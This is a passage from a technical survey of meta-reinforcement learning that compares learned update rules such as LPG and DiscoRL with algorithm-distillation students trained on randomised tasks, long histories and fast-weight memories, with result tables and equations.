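The outer loop changes η to make π̂ larger in similar situations if a step in direction g improved the agent, and smaller if the step made the agent worse. The return J comes from the agent's behaviour after the update, so the outer loop evaluates the rule by its effect on the agent. When there are several updates, the same calculation runs back through each of them.

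Memory limits how many of the agent's updates the training can differentiate through. Oh and colleagues used five at a time, although an agent on the simplest grid worlds made about 2,300 in its lifetime. This short window probably favours rules that raise reward quickly. The training also needed penalties on extreme outputs and a separate procedure to choose the agent's learning rate in each environment, and it tended to become unstable if any one of these was removed.

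### From toy worlds to Atari

LPG was trained on 15 toy environments: ten grid worlds where the agent collects objects, and five chains where the first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end. On most of the 15, agents trained with LPG outperformed agents trained with A2C, the single-process version of A3C. A variant that received an ordinary value function instead of learning its own predictions did much worse than LPG.

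Oh and colleagues then examined what y had come to represent, which was something close to a critic's value estimate but more detailed. A small network could recover the true value of a state from y almost as accurately as from a standard value estimate, and could also recover values for shorter horizons, which the standard estimate did not contain. When two agents started with different random predictions, LPG brought them to nearly the same predictions.

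The team next used the frozen rule to train new agents on 57 Atari games. The agents learned from the screen and exceeded human scores on 14 of them. LPG beat A2C on a few games, including Tutankham, but did worse overall. It learned slowly on Breakout, and it settled early on a poor policy on Yars' Revenge. Results improved quickly as the number of toy environments grew, and the delayed-reward chains helped especially.

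This is clearly test 3 (a task of another family), since nothing in a grid world resembles an Atari screen. However, Oh and colleagues did use two Atari games to choose among trained versions of LPG and to set the agents' learning rate, and they added a baseline to the update.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL applies the same idea on a much larger scale. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from one shared rule (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, in *disco rl*, the summary of their *Nature* article). The researchers trained a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and a second, Disco103, on those games plus Procgen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

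The team tested Disco57 on Procgen and DMLab-30, which were not among its training environments. They also used both versions of the rule to train agents on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The developers report that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing algorithms across their benchmarks. Adding more varied environments made the rule stronger. Its predictions captured events such as large upcoming rewards, much as LPG's had.

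Results were more mixed in an outside test. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used Disco103 to train small networks on six games and compared them with DQN. Gaspard also trained a new rule of the same type, GREMLIN, on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table shows the average return of five agents after 4 million steps.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
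|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 learned Acrobot and LunarLander, two control problems outside its 103 training environments, though less well than DQN. The four Atari games were among its training games, but here the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. Disco103 beat DQN on two of the four and learned almost nothing on Breakout. These agents were small and trained for far fewer than the 200 million steps used in the published Atari tests, so the comparison does not show the rule's best performance.

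GREMLIN's scores are lower but perhaps more surprising. Its training games always had four actions and lasted 128 steps, and no person had designed their rules. It still improved on the untrained rule in all six games, though not reliably. On Space Invaders, three agents scored about as well as DQN and two did worse than with the untrained rule.

Disco103 also has its own recurrent state, which carries information between updates. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this state's contribution by resetting it to zero after every update. On Catch, a simple game with a falling ball and a paddle, the intact rule worked with rewards multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. With the resets, it worked only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The frozen rule thus adapts to each new task through its hidden state, as well as changing the agent's weights.

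To test adaptation to a changing task, Luo also reversed the effects of the actions in Catch. Disco103 seemed to recover faster than DQN, but the advantage disappeared when both had equally large stores of past experience to learn from. Although it was discovered on 103 games, Disco103 explored no better than A2C and DQN on DeepSea, where a reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct moves. All three reliably solved sequences of up to 12 moves.

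### Why learned update rules cross task families

LPG's inputs are rewards, probabilities and predictions, which have the same form in every environment. They don't include observations or the identities of actions, so the same LSTM can train an agent with two actions or eighteen. A distilled student usually works only with the observations and actions of its training tasks.

This restriction also rules out some shortcuts. Relabelling the arms of a bandit does not change LPG's input, so LPG cannot learn to favour odd-numbered arms. RL² can learn such a preference, as its poor result on the swapped arms showed.

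The second reason is that the agent's weights still change. LPG only has to output how strongly to reinforce each action, and ordinary backpropagation computes the change to each weight. LPG's LSTM has 256 units, yet it trained Atari agents with more than a million weights. A distilled student has only its hidden state, both to determine how strongly to reinforce each action and to change its behaviour accordingly.

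Evolved Policy Gradients suggests that changing an agent's weights is not enough to make a learning rule general. Its agents also learn by gradient descent, but its loss network takes observations and actions as input, which ties it to one kind of body. Oh and colleagues classify the method as domain-specific. Its training tasks were also much less varied than LPG's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss network's inputs.

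Weight changes are not strictly necessary either. In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) identified two properties that learned objectives have and typical recurrent learners lack: the same rule applies throughout the agent, and reordering the inputs or outputs makes no difference. They built these properties into a system that, like RL², represents the policy and the learning algorithm in a single network. It generalised better to unfamiliar observations, actions and environments. A distilled student might benefit from the same design, though they trained their system to maximise reward, not to imitate a teacher.

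### Costs

RL² needs a great deal of experience in advance, but then adapts to a new world within a few episodes. On the small random worlds, its outer loop made up to 10,000 updates with 250,000 steps each, for a total of up to 2.5 billion steps. An agent trained with LPG instead starts every new task with random weights, and it often needed millions of steps even on the toy tasks.

Discovering an update rule also takes a lot of compute. LPG took about 10 billion steps and a day on 16 cores of Google's TPU chips. According to Gaspard, Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores, about 320 times as many core-hours on a newer chip. That much compute is worthwhile only if researchers reuse the rule on many tasks.

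Both approaches also require environments that can run throughout training, because the outer loop has to measure the effect of changing the rule. Distillation can work from recorded histories alone. It also avoids the difficulty RL² had with 50-armed bandits, where the outer loop had to learn to explore well from reward.

### The four tests

| Test | RL² and similar networks | LPG and DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|
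| 1. Improvement past the training horizon | No, in the maze test | Probably yes |
| 2. New task, same family | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Another family | Not shown | Yes, with uneven results |
| 4. Higher return than in the training histories | No teacher to exceed | No teacher to exceed |

LPG's advantage on test 1 comes partly from its design. The LSTM starts afresh with each batch of 20 steps and keeps no record of how long the agent has been learning. The agent's weights store its progress, so the LSTM doesn't have to store a number that keeps growing during a long run. An agent's lifetime was at most 30 million steps on the toy tasks, while the Atari runs lasted 200 million frames, or about 50 million decisions at the usual four frames per action. The DiscoRL paper also reports good results with more data than its agents had during discovery. On Yars' Revenge, however, LPG stopped improving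 early, so neither finding guarantees continued improvement.

Test 4 needs a different standard because these methods have no recorded teacher. A reasonable substitute is the algorithm a researcher would otherwise have copied. RL² beat the best hand-designed method on small random worlds over 10 episodes, and LPG beat A2C on most of its toy tasks. A perfect copy of either competitor would only have matched the original. RL² lost its advantage in longer trials, and LPG's did not carry over to most Atari games.

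## Distillation on randomised and widely varied tasks

Learned Policy Gradient works in unfamiliar environments partly because its inputs do not include the agent's observations or the identities of its actions. A distilled student receives both, so it can learn things that apply only to one room or one robot. Several groups have tried to prevent this by changing what the observations and actions mean from task to task, or by generating so many different tasks that memorising them no longer helps.

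### One robot made into many tasks

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, started from recordings of PPO learning to control a simulated robot. For each training task j they draw two random matrices, S_j and A_j, and replace every observation s and action a in the recording:

s → S_j s,  a → A_j a.

The rewards stay the same. Suppose a robot observes its position x and its speed v. One matrix might turn these into (0.6x − 0.8v, 0.8x + 0.6v), and another might swap them and reverse a sign. A rule such as "push left when the first number is positive" then works on one task and fails on the next, so the student has to infer from its context how the numbers relate to position and speed.

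The idea came from earlier experiments with images, which *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) describes alongside the robot work. A transformer received a series of labelled images and had to label the next one. Each task scrambled the pixels with a random projection and shuffled the labels. Increasing the number of training tasks was enough to change what the transformer learned to do. With few tasks, it memorised them. With more, it learned to identify which training task it was facing, but it could not learn new ones. With a very large number, it could also learn new tasks, including tasks built from a different set of images.

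Too much variety from the start can stall training. In one image experiment, the loss barely fell for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. The stall disappeared when a fixed share of each batch used the same shuffling of the labels. The network first memorised this frequent task and then learned more generally.

For the robots, the projections turn every observation into 64 numbers and every action into 16, so one network can control robots with different numbers of sensors and motors. The student's context contains excerpts from PPO policies that are g updates apart, in order of improvement, and the student learns to match the action probabilities of the last policy. Increasing g thins the history, as Laskin and colleagues did by keeping every tenth episode. On a 3 × 3 grid world, students with a larger g learned faster.

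Projections have a limit, because every training task still uses the same robot. The standard version of Ant, a four-legged walking robot, has 27 sensor readings and eight motors, so each pair of matrices contains 1,856 random numbers. Estimating these from context is much harder than identifying one of 81 goal squares. But a student that managed it could then walk as PPO's ant did, without learning from reward. That skill would be useless on a different robot, so the important test is on other robots.

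### From Ant to other robots

Kirsch first reports results without projections. A student trained only on an ant rewarded for running in one direction did not learn to run in the other. A student trained on both directions could adapt to either, although in some runs it inferred the wrong direction and kept running that way.

The main experiment trained a student on Ant with random projections and tested it on three other simulated systems: Reacher (an arm that has to touch a target), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Cartpole (a cart that balances a pole). The student's average return rose on all three while its weights stayed frozen. These systems differ from Ant in their bodies, dynamics and rewards, so the experiment falls under test 3, a task of another family.

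The gains are small, however. On HalfCheetah, the student's return rises only within a range of about −200 to −100, whereas PPO's reaches roughly 2,000. On Cartpole, the student's return stays between about 250 and 400 out of a possible 1,000. Kirsch reports that the student tends to need less experience than PPO at first but stops improving early, at a much lower return. The projections also make Ant itself harder. The student's returns on Ant reached the thousands within 30 episodes without projections, but were still in the hundreds after more than 100 episodes with them.

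### A dispute over the learning curves

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doubts that imitation can produce a system that keeps learning, argued about these results with a commenter online in 2026. He asked whether the student ever earned much more reward than anything in its training data by finding strategies that PPO had not yet found. An easy test would be to stop recording PPO well before it converges and see whether the student keeps improving past that point.

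The commenter pointed to a chart for Ant on which the student's return climbs over 30 episodes while a second curve stays flat. Both of them took the flat curve to be the PPO teacher. Byrnes replied that a student cannot learn to improve by imitating a teacher that does not improve, so the student must have trained on later episodes in which PPO did much better. The steep curve would then show only that the student had learned PPO's eventual solution. The commenter eventually agreed about this chart. On the grid world, the student with a gap of 8 was nearly optimal after about 40 episodes, and its training data must have come from a PPO run about eight times as long.

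Kirsch's thesis supports Byrnes on this point. The student's targets are defined as the actions of policies that PPO has already updated many times, and in a talk Kirsch and colleagues described the method as distilling "an accelerated PPO". The thesis labels the flat curve on the Ant chart "Random policy", so the curve isn't the teacher's, at least in that version. The chart shows that the student does better than chance on the robot it trained on. This is no evidence that it passes test 4, which requires a higher return than any in the training histories.

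The commenter still thought the transfer to other robots was real, but was less confident than before. Byrnes objected that the PPO baseline looked suspiciously poor and that the chart did not show how much reward a random or motionless robot would earn. In the thesis, PPO finishes far above the student on all four robots, so a weak baseline does not explain the student's final results. Badly chosen PPO settings could still exaggerate the student's early lead.

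The lack of a comparison with a motionless robot is a more serious problem. HalfCheetah's standard reward is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared motor commands. With six motors and commands drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the penalty averages 0.1 × 6 × 1/3 = 0.2 per step, or 200 over an episode of 1,000 steps. A cheetah that stands still scores about 0. The student's score starts near that of random commands and ends well below 0, so the student could have improved just by moving less. Reacher has a similar penalty, which lowers a random policy's score by about 33 points per episode, and the student's score there rises from about −60 to −20.

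PPO's policies usually become less random as they improve, and the student could have copied this trend from its training histories. Its return on a new robot would then rise even if it did not use the rewards, much as in the noise experiments of Zisman and colleagues. A test run with the rewards removed or shuffled would show whether it used them. Without such a test, the transfer is weak evidence that the student carried a learning rule from one robot to another. Kirsch and colleagues presented their results as early.

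### Randomly generated decision problems

Projections change only how a task appears to the student, whereas *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) randomises the tasks themselves. Its generator, AnyMDP, produces tasks with up to 128 numbered states and five actions. It randomly chooses where each action leads from each state and how much reward it earns. The states are also numbered at random, so states with consecutive numbers need not be close to each other in the task.

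Purely random problems tend to be too easy, because an agent soon stumbles on good states. AnyMDP therefore ranks the states and restricts how far a single action can move the agent up the ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that the share of time a random agent spends in state j, written p(s_j), then falls exponentially with its rank:

C₁ε^(j−b) < p(s_j) < C₂(1 − δ)^(j−b),

where b marks the rank from which the bound holds and the other symbols are constants. If each state gets 60 per cent as many visits as the one below it, a state ten ranks higher gets only 0.6 per cent as many. The generator also makes the top state more valuable than the starting states, so an agent has to explore step by step and build on what it has found.

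The student, OmniRL, is an RWKV-7, a modern recurrent network whose state is a set of matrices. It trained on 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each, or about 6 billion steps. Several kinds of agent produced these sequences, including random, short-sighted, Q-learning and optimal ones. A tag marked which kind of agent had chosen each action, but it was sometimes hidden from the student.

Wang and colleagues knew the rules of each problem, so they could calculate the optimal action and use it as the training target in every sequence. OmniRL therefore resembles the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) more than algorithm distillation, which trains a network to copy a learner's next action. It has no policy-gradient teacher.

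Wang and colleagues then tested OmniRL with frozen weights on new random problems and on standard small benchmarks that were not in its training data. They compared it with PPO and with a version of Q-learning that adds an exploration bonus, both tuned for the test tasks. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100. The step counts show how long each method took to come within 1 per cent of its own best score.

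| Task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL | Steps, PPO | Steps, OmniRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random problems, 16 states | 92.0 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 476,000 | 2,000 |
| New random problems, 128 states | 73.2 | 49.0 | 80.2 | 1.3 million | 36,300 |
| Bandits with 5 arms | 92.1 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 1,200 | 103 |
| Dark Room, 10 × 10 | 89 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 15,700 | 2,800 |
| FrozenLake, firm ice | 95.3 | 96.8 | 99.8 | 18,200 | 300 |
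| FrozenLake, slippery ice | 96 | 95.6 | 79.5 | 73,600 | 7,700 |
| Pendulum, normal gravity | 90.2 | 98.3 | 73.4 | 186,000 | 33,000 |

FrozenLake is a grid with holes to avoid, and on slippery ice the agent often slides in a direction it did not choose. OmniRL learned far faster than PPO on every task in the table, but its final performance was much worse than PPO's on slippery ice, the pendulum and bandits. Wang and colleagues also had to divide the pendulum's continuous positions and speeds into 60 states, and they found that OmniRL depended on suitably adjusted rewards.

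The Dark Room result is better evidence for test 3 than the robot experiments are. OmniRL had never trained on a room, and it receives each square as an arbitrary number, so it has to learn which actions lead to the rewarded square before it can use Marks's heuristic of returning there. However, every task has the same format of numbered states and at most five actions.

The standard benchmarks also share some structure with the training problems. Wang and colleagues ranked the states of several benchmarks by how often a random agent visits them. As in AnyMDP, single actions mostly led to states of similar rank, and rarely visited states tended to be the valuable ones. A second student trained on Garnet, an older generator without this structure. It scored 99.0 on new 16-state Garnet problems but only 47.8 on AnyMDP problems of the same size, and 0 on the pendulum. Training on random tasks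 is therefore not enough if the tasks are so easy that they don't require careful exploration.

OmniRL also provides some evidence on test 1, improvement past the training horizon. On the 128-state problems, it took 36,300 steps, three times the length of its training sequences, to approach its best score. The comparison gives no score at step 12,000, so the late gains may have been small.

The results are less encouraging for copying a learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues trained several methods, including algorithm distillation with a Q-learning teacher, on a smaller collection of 16-state problems. OmniRL outperformed algorithm distillation by a wide margin on new problems, and also outperformed DPT and noise distillation. Varied tasks thus helped most when the student learned from optimal actions at every step, which are available only if someone can already solve the training tasks.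 *ICR-RL* (2025) criticises OmniRL for depending on massive pre-training and working only in discrete environments.

### More training tasks, slower learning

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks while keeping the number of sequences at 128,000. They measured how far the student's prediction loss L_t had fallen after t steps of context, as a share of its starting value:

d_t = 1 − L_t/L_0.

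| Training tasks | Best d_t on new tasks | Steps to reach 80%, training tasks | Steps to reach 80%, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | 880 | Never |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | Never | Never |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

When trained on 100 tasks, the student adapts quickly to those tasks and hardly at all to new ones. For a training task, it only has to identify which of the 100 it has been given, which takes less than 7 bits. A student that cannot do this has to learn the task itself by exploring 80 combinations of 16 states and five actions, and some of the states are hard to reach. When trained on 128,000 tasks, the student takes about as long to adapt to training tasks as to new ones, as one would expect if it were no longer identifying them.

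A student that adapts quickly may therefore be recognising its task rather than learning it. On tasks close to the training set, a student that recognises its task will beat one that learns it, at least at first. Wang and colleagues recommend judging students by their performance at the end of a long run. Longer training can also make the problem worse. With 10,000 tasks or fewer, it eventually reduced performance on new tasks while performance on familiar ones kept improving.

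The guarantee for DPT also favours varied training tasks. It no longer holds if a test task had zero probability in training, which is less likely when the generator can produce a very wide range of small problems. On this view, OmniRL may still be inferring its task, but from a set so large that the inference requires the same exploration as learning would.

### Many tasks with a policy-gradient teacher

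XLand-100B is closer to the original form of algorithm distillation, because its histories come from PPO. Nikulin and colleagues recorded 2.5 billion episodes on 28,876 grid-world tasks, which took 50,000 hours of GPU time. Each task combines a goal with up to nine hidden rules. A rule might replace two adjacent objects with a new one. An agent may have to trigger several rules in the right order while seeing only the 5 × 5 area around it.

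This is more than enough tasks by OmniRL's standard, but Nikulin and colleagues report that common in-context methods generalised poorly to new and diverse tasks. Even on the simpler dataset, where tasks have a goal but no rules, students finished with less than half their teachers' return, so the number of tasks is not the only thing that matters.

The way the team collected the histories may be part of the reason. PPO often failed on the harder tasks when it started from scratch, so the team first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks, with the goal and rules included in its input, and then fine-tuned it on each task separately. The main dataset therefore records a pretrained agent adapting to a task, and gives a student few examples of an untrained agent learning how the environment works.

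PPO also trained in thousands of copies of the environment at once, but each saved history covers only about 120,000 steps from one copy. The student therefore never sees at least 99.9 per cent of the experience behind the teacher's updates, a larger share than in Laskin and colleagues' setup with 100 actors. It has to predict changes in behaviour when most of what caused them is missing from its input. Adding more tasks does not fix this, because each new history has the same gap.

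OmniRL avoids both difficulties because its optimal targets do not depend on anyone's past experience. Its problems are also fully visible, while an XLand agent has to remember what lies outside its view, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters most. Of the work covered here, XLand-100B tests students that copy a policy-gradient learner on the widest range of tasks, and its results are among the least successful.

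### New actions and new machines

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* introduces a headless version of algorithm distillation that lets the student use a new set of actions, while the structure of the task can stay the same. It represents each action as a random vector, and the student outputs a vector that the system matches to the closest available action. Because the vectors keep changing during training, the student can learn what an action does only from its context. This is close to what Kirsch and colleagues do with random projections, but for discrete actions such as the arms of a bandit.

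Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) take a more direct route in *Vintix*, training a single model on histories from several robot and control domains. They tested it on new tasks from two of these domains, Meta-World (a robot arm that handles objects) and Bi-DexHands (a pair of robotic hands). The model started with an empty context and no description of the task. The paper shows one successful attempt and one failure in each of the two domains, so the model can solve some new tasks, but four attempts do not establish how often it succeeds. A new task for a familiar robot arm also falls under test 2 rather than test 3, since the body and its controls are the same.

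Some newer work still uses narrow tests. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) trains on 80 goals in a 10 × 10 Dark Room and tests on the remaining 20. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses language models, which keep earlier episodes in their context while the task's rules stay the same. It trains them with reinforcement learning, so it is closer to RL² than to distillation.

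Task variety seems most useful when it makes a particular shortcut fail. Random projections keep a student from relying on fixed responses to particular sensor readings, and random transitions keep it from relying on a memorised map. Adding tasks that leave the shortcut intact, such as more goals in the same room, helps much less. Even with the right variety, a student can handle only inputs and outputs it can represent. OmniRL needs continuous observations divided into numbered states, whereas PPO can learn from the raw values.

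## Longer learning histories and larger memories

A student trained on suitable tasks must still keep enough of its own experience to learn from it. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* points out that learning histories can run to millions of steps, while Laskin and colleagues' grid-world students needed a context of only about 200 steps. In the single-actor Key-to-Door experiment, a complete history covered 2,000 episodes of 50 steps, or 100,000 steps. If the student reads each observation, action and reward separately, that makes 300,000 elements, 500 times as many as in four episodes, or 200 steps. Attention compares every element with all the earlier ones, so reading the whole history would take about 250,000 times as many comparisons as reading four episodes.

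Transformer students use a sliding window of recent steps, whereas a policy-gradient teacher's weights carry the effect of every reward since training began. With a longer memory, the student could respond to an old reward directly instead of inferring it from the agent's later behaviour.

### A recurrent state instead of a window

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network designed for long sequences. Irie and Gershman write the core of its update as

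s_t = r_t ⊙ s_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ x_t,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate r_t sets how much of each number in the old state survives, and i_t sets how much of the input x_t enters. An LSTM updates its memory cell in the same way, but its gates also depend on the previous state, whereas Mamba's depend only on the current input and perhaps a few before it. A computer can therefore process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and each new action takes the same amount of computation however long the run has lasted.

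Mamba's simpler gates restrict what one layer can compute, because the layer can only rescale its old state and add a term that depends on the input. This is enough to track UCB's counts exactly, since r_t can stay at 1 while each pull adds 1 to one entry. One layer cannot exactly reproduce the policy-gradient bandit update, because the change in the learner's preference difference d is a nonlinear function of d. Several stacked layers can come closer.

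In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Samuel Beaussant and Mehdi Mounsif trained Mamba students on four simulated robots. In each environment, the student has to discover something its observations do not reveal.

| Environment | What the student has to find | Steps per episode | Teacher | Training tasks | Teacher's steps per task | Episodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
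| Reacher-Goal | A target for a two-link arm | 50 | SAC | 70 | 100,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Pusher-Goal | A cylinder and the place to push it to | 100 | PPO | 35 | 500,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | The required running speed | 200 | SAC | 15 | 400,000 | 1 in 8 |
| Ant-Dir | The required running direction | 200 | DroQ | 30 | 500,000 | 1 in 10 |

SAC and DroQ reuse stored experience, so they need fewer steps than PPO, but their performance can change sharply from one moment to the next. Beaussant and Mounsif expected a student to copy this instability along with the learning, and considered this when choosing a teacher for each environment. They used PPO as the teacher only for Pusher-Goal.

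Thinning made the histories manageable. On Ant-Dir, keeping one episode in ten reduced a history from 2,500 episodes (500,000 steps) to 250 (50,000 steps). If more episodes are kept, training takes more compute and the student may learn more slowly, since it copies smaller improvements. Beaussant and Mounsif also combined each step's observation, action, reward and next observation into a single element, which shortened the sequences to a third of their length.

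Because the actions are continuous, the training loss was the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's. The best prediction under this loss is the teacher's average action. If similar histories led half of the teachers to push left and half to push right, the ideal student would not push. The student also outputs a single action instead of sampling from a distribution, so it cannot explore by chance as the bandit students did.

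Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size in all four environments, on tasks neither had trained on. The difference was small on Reacher-Goal and Half-Cheetah-Vel and larger on Pusher-Goal and Ant-Dir. On Ant-Dir, the transformer did worst of all the methods compared.

The effect of context length varied by environment. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, only students trained on complete thinned histories learned effectively. The others stopped improving after their first attempts. On Ant-Dir, shorter contexts also worked, but the longest gave the best results. On Pusher-Goal, students with short contexts solved new tasks almost immediately, but those with the full history did better, apparently because they explored more. On Reacher-Goal, a shorter context made learning faster. Beaussant and Mounsif conclude that harder tasks need longer contexts. However, the environments also differ in teacher,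 thinning and number of training tasks, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the variation.

These are all cases of test 2, a new task from the same family, and some of the new tasks are very close to the old ones. With 30 random training directions on Ant-Dir, a new direction is on average about 6 degrees from the nearest one. A student that only recognised the nearest training direction would lose about 1 per cent of its speed in the required direction. The students did not pass test 4 either. They came close to their teachers' final return on Reacher-Goal but fell further behind in the other three environments.

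### Compressing old steps into a few vectors

Recurrent Algorithm Distillation (RAD), the method of Ma and colleagues, keeps attention for recent steps and adds a recurrent memory for older ones. In Dark Room, the student holds up to 25 recent steps in full. It also holds 15 latent tokens, which are vectors of 64 numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. It attends to both when it chooses an action. Once it has collected 25 steps, it updates its memory:

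1. A second transformer, the compressor, reads the latent tokens z and the 25 steps, and produces 15 candidate vectors c.
2. From z and c, the network computes a gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each number, and a correction δ.
3. The memory becomes z ← (1 − g) ⊙ z + g ⊙ (c + δ).
4. The student drops all but the last five steps and continues.

If g were 0.1 everywhere, each update would keep 90 per cent of the old content, and about 35 per cent would remain after ten updates. Each cycle covers 20 new steps, the length of a Dark Room episode, so ten updates take ten episodes. The network can also learn to keep g close to 0 for numbers that should last, such as those encoding the goal's position.

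The latent tokens are a hidden state, which makes this student a recurrent network. The state contains 960 numbers, close to the 1,024 in the LSTM student of Laskin and colleagues. But the LSTM updated its state at every step, while RAD updates its state only once every 20 steps. A history of 1,000 steps therefore takes about 50 updates, so training errors pass back through far fewer stages. In the grid worlds, Ma and colleagues shorten the path further by passing errors back through only the last five updates. As a result, the student in Dark Room gets no direct training signal for keeping information longer than about six episodes.

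Training has two phases. The compressor first learns to produce latent tokens from which another network can reconstruct the original steps. The whole system then trains to predict the teacher's actions, as in ordinary algorithm distillation.

The benefit of the memory is clearest in the delayed bandit, where unrewarded steps interrupt the pulls. The students trained on 1,000 UCB histories with 50 pulls before and 50 after a 50-step interruption. Ma and colleagues then tested them on 100 new bandits with interruptions of 0, 50, 100 and 200 steps. After 50-step interruptions, RAD and a transformer with a long window both retained what they had learned. At 100 and 200 steps, RAD still matched UCB, but the long-window transformer performed substantially worse.

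The transformer's window holds 300 steps, the length of the longest test, so its failure cannot have come from losing early pulls. A more likely cause is the way it marks positions. It learns a separate vector for each position in the window, and training histories of 150 steps fill only half of the positions, leaving the other vectors untrained. RAD reuses the same positions after each compression, so a longer run does not lead it to untrained ones. A transformer that marked positions differently might have done better.

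The test is also somewhat easier than it sounds. The interrupting steps are marked by their own observation, so the student can learn to ignore them. The number of real pulls also stays at 100, however long the interruption. The experiment therefore shows that RAD remembers for longer than it had to in training, but not that it keeps learning for longer, which test 1 requires.

In the grid worlds, Ma and colleagues used PPO as the teacher, so the experiments pair a recurrent student with a policy-gradient learner. PPO ran in 100 parallel copies that shared 100,000 steps, so each recorded history is 1,000 steps long, or 50 episodes in Dark Room and 20 in Key-to-Door. RAD got more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation in both, even though the ordinary student's context window covered four Dark Room episodes or two Key-to-Door episodes. RAD needed 19 per cent of the ordinary student's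 computation per action in Dark Room and 42 per cent in Key-to-Door.

In a comparison relevant to test 1, Ma and colleagues ran several versions of the compressor in Dark Room for more than 50 episodes, past the training horizon. All of them improved with experience, and the version they adopted outperformed the others mainly after that point. This may be because it kept improving, or because the others got worse. A task with a single fixed goal also leaves little to learn after 50 episodes.

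RAD was also tested on the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World. Each student trained on one kind of movement, such as reaching or pushing, with 50 arrangements of objects and goals, and was then tested on 50 new ones. RAD generally matched or beat the ordinary student while using 7 per cent as much computation.

The savings apply only after training. On the delayed bandit, RAD needed about 60,000 training updates to reach its best performance, more than either transformer, not counting the first phase, which trains the compressor. Ma and colleagues name training stability as a key limitation, because a recurrent memory brings back backpropagation through time. A longer memory also does not supply the missing experience of the other 99 PPO copies.

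### Memory in the form of a weight matrix

A recurrent network can also store its experience in a matrix that works like a layer of weights. Researchers call these fast weights, because they change at every step, while the slow weights that control the changes stay fixed after training. For each input, the slow weights compute a key k, a value v, a query q and a learning rate β. In the simplest version, the network stores the value under the key by adding a matrix to its memory W and then reads the memory with the query:

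W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t ⊗ k_t,  y_t = W_t q_t.

The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, a matrix of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this design from the early 1990s is mathematically equivalent to a transformer's attention without the softmax. The design therefore has a transformer's keys and values but a memory of fixed size.

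*One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) describes two problems that pure addition causes. Keys that are not at right angles to one another share entries of the matrix, so storing one value disturbs others. The network also writes without checking what the memory already contains. If it stores 0.5 under the key (1, 0) and then 0.7 under the same key, the memory returns 1.2.

Schlag and colleagues replaced addition with the delta rule:

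W_t = W_{t−1} + β_t(v_t − W_{t−1}k_t) ⊗ k_t.

W_{t−1}k_t is what the memory currently returns for the key, so the network writes only the difference between the new value and what is already stored. In the example, β = 1 gives 0.7 and β = 0.5 gives 0.6. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) derives the rule from the squared error ½‖Wk − v‖². The gradient of this error with respect to W is (Wk − v) ⊗ k, so one step of size β against the gradient is the delta rule. Such a network performs gradient descent on its memory at every step while its slow weights stay frozen.

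This memory can implement a simple bandit learner. If the key identifies the chosen arm and the value is the reward r, the entry for that arm changes by β(r − Q), where Q is its old content. Miller and colleagues' Q-learning teacher kept the same running average. If the key is the same on every step, the memory stores the baseline V instead.

The policy-gradient step is harder. It changes the preferences by α(r − b)(e_a − π), which is again a number times a vector, but π depends on the preferences already in the memory. An ordinary fast-weight layer computes its keys from the input alone, so another part of the network has to supply π. Liang and Lai's attention block had a similar problem when it wasn't given the precomputed gradient of log π.

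A matrix memory greatly reduces the number of weights needed to hold a large state. The small policy network and its optimiser had 13,830 numbers of state, which would require about 191 million connections in a plain recurrent student. A 118 × 118 matrix has 13,924 entries, and computing k, v, q and β from an input of 118 numbers takes only 41,890 slow weights. The memory's update also suits a student that copies gradient descent, because both the update and a layer's gradient on a single example are outer products. But a matrix with keys of length 118 can hold at most 118 of them without interference, so it can have room for the teacher's weights without having room for an exact record of the teacher's experience.

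Gated versions of the delta rule also let the network fade old content by an amount that depends on the input. *MemBodied* (2026) applies a memory from this line of work to robot control.

### A network that rewrites its own weights

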